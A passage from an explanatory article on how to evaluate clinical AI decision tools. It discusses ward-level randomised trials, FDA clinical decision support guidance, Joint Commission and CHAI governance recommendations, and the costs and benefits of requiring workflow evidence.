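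Finally, the hospital randomly chooses six of the 12 wards to receive alerts for a year. The researchers count kidney injuries and record how often staff act on the alerts, how long this takes and what extra tasks it creates.

Suppose kidney injuries fall slightly on the wards with alerts, but patients there go home an hour later because pharmacists take longer to prepare their medicines. Most of the delayed patients never had an alert, so a study that followed only flagged patients would miss the delay.

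The trial could also have missed the disruption if the hospital had randomised patients instead of wards, even if it had been well run. Half the patients on each ward would then have had alerts, but all the patients on a ward would have shared the same busy pharmacist. Both groups would have gone home late, so a comparison between them would not have shown the delay that the tool caused.

Randomising wards has drawbacks too. With only 12 wards, an unusually good or badly staffed one can distort the result, so researchers may need to recruit several hospitals. Many of the trials that Han and colleagues reviewed reported no time data. Even a trial that records everything can't establish how the tool will perform at a hospital where no pharmacist is available.

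### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision tools, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. An exempt tool can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must use medical information, such as test results or published guidelines, to give a health professional recommendations without replacing her judgement. She must also be able to review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

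Software that reads mammograms or photographs of the retina is therefore a device. A sepsis alarm is also a device, because FDA thinks a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the alarm and is more prone to automation bias. The invented kidney alert would probably be a device too, since FDA gives the example of software that predicts a heart problem within 24 hours. But the agency does not intend to enforce device rules on certain software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It might treat a survival forecast for heart-pump patients the same way.

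The FDA recommends that developers of exempt tools describe the intended users, the data the tool needs, and how they developed and validated it. The tool should also show the clinician when a patient's data are missing. In some cases, developers may need usability tests to check that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. The guidance is not binding and does not cover evidence about delays, extra tasks or how often clinicians use a tool.

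FDA's examples of exempt tools make assumptions about workflow. The clinician is "expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the studies or guidelines behind the advice. The agency doesn't recommend measuring whether clinicians have that time, and they could easily lack it at Penda's clinics or on a crowded ward.

The guidance mainly covers which tools count as devices. Other rules set out the evidence that device makers must provide, so the guidance doesn't establish that FDA never considers workflow. But the agency has also withdrawn a separate document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

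### What hospital accreditors ask for

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops recommendations for medical AI, issued guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It warns that introducing AI can disrupt established processes, cause errors and create resistance among staff, even when the FDA has approved the tool.

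The two organisations recommend that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that resembles local patients. They also recommend that hospitals then train staff and keep monitoring the tool, including its reliability, the quality of its data and outcomes relevant to its use. A hospital could count staff time as one of those outcomes, but the guidance does not mention it, so it would not require the invented hospital to time the pharmacist's calls.

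The guidance and the certification programme that the Joint Commission launched in June 2026 are both voluntary. Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) explains that the programme assesses a hospital's governance, monitoring and training, but not individual products or whether a particular use is appropriate. A hospital with good committees and training could presumably be certified even if its nurses ignored most of their alerts.

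### The case against asking for more

Neither FDA's guidance nor the Joint Commission's requires evidence about workflow, and some people think they already demand too much. Critics of FDA's previous (2022) guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions and held back new tools, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The Joint Commission and CHAI also favour voluntary reporting of safety problems, partly to avoid "stifling regulatory burden".

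Trials are expensive. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, research assistants had to phone nearly 10,000 patients twice. A large company could pay for this, but a small one with a better tool might not be able to. If regulators required such a trial for every product, hospitals might have fewer tools to choose from and pay higher prices.

Delay can also lead to deaths. If the software in the Taiwanese electrocardiogram trial prevents one death for every 143 patients, then at hospitals that treat 14,300 similar patients a year, about 100 more patients would die if the hospitals waited a year for more evidence. But nobody would have known about the benefit without the trial, and delaying a harmful tool by a year would save lives.

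The hardest problem is that tools change before researchers finish studying them. Epic released a new sepsis model about a year after the Michigan study of the first one appeared, and the large independent test of the new version did not come out until 2026. The model in the Kenyan trial is also out of date. A hospital that waited for a trial of the current version of every tool might never install one.

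However, some evidence stays useful after the model is updated. The invented hospital would need to recheck the model's accuracy after each update, which it could do by running the model silently for a few weeks. But an update would not change when the surgeons do their round or how many wards the pharmacist covers, so what the hospital learned about who should receive the alerts would probably still apply, although a version with half as many false alarms would need much less of the pharmacist's time.

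Measuring how a tool changes clinical work needn't take years. A hospital already running a pilot can time a sample of calls and count extra blood tests at little additional cost. A randomised trial would be excessive for a tool that only finds old letters in a patient's record, but it is reasonable to expect more evidence for an alert that interrupts staff on every ward.
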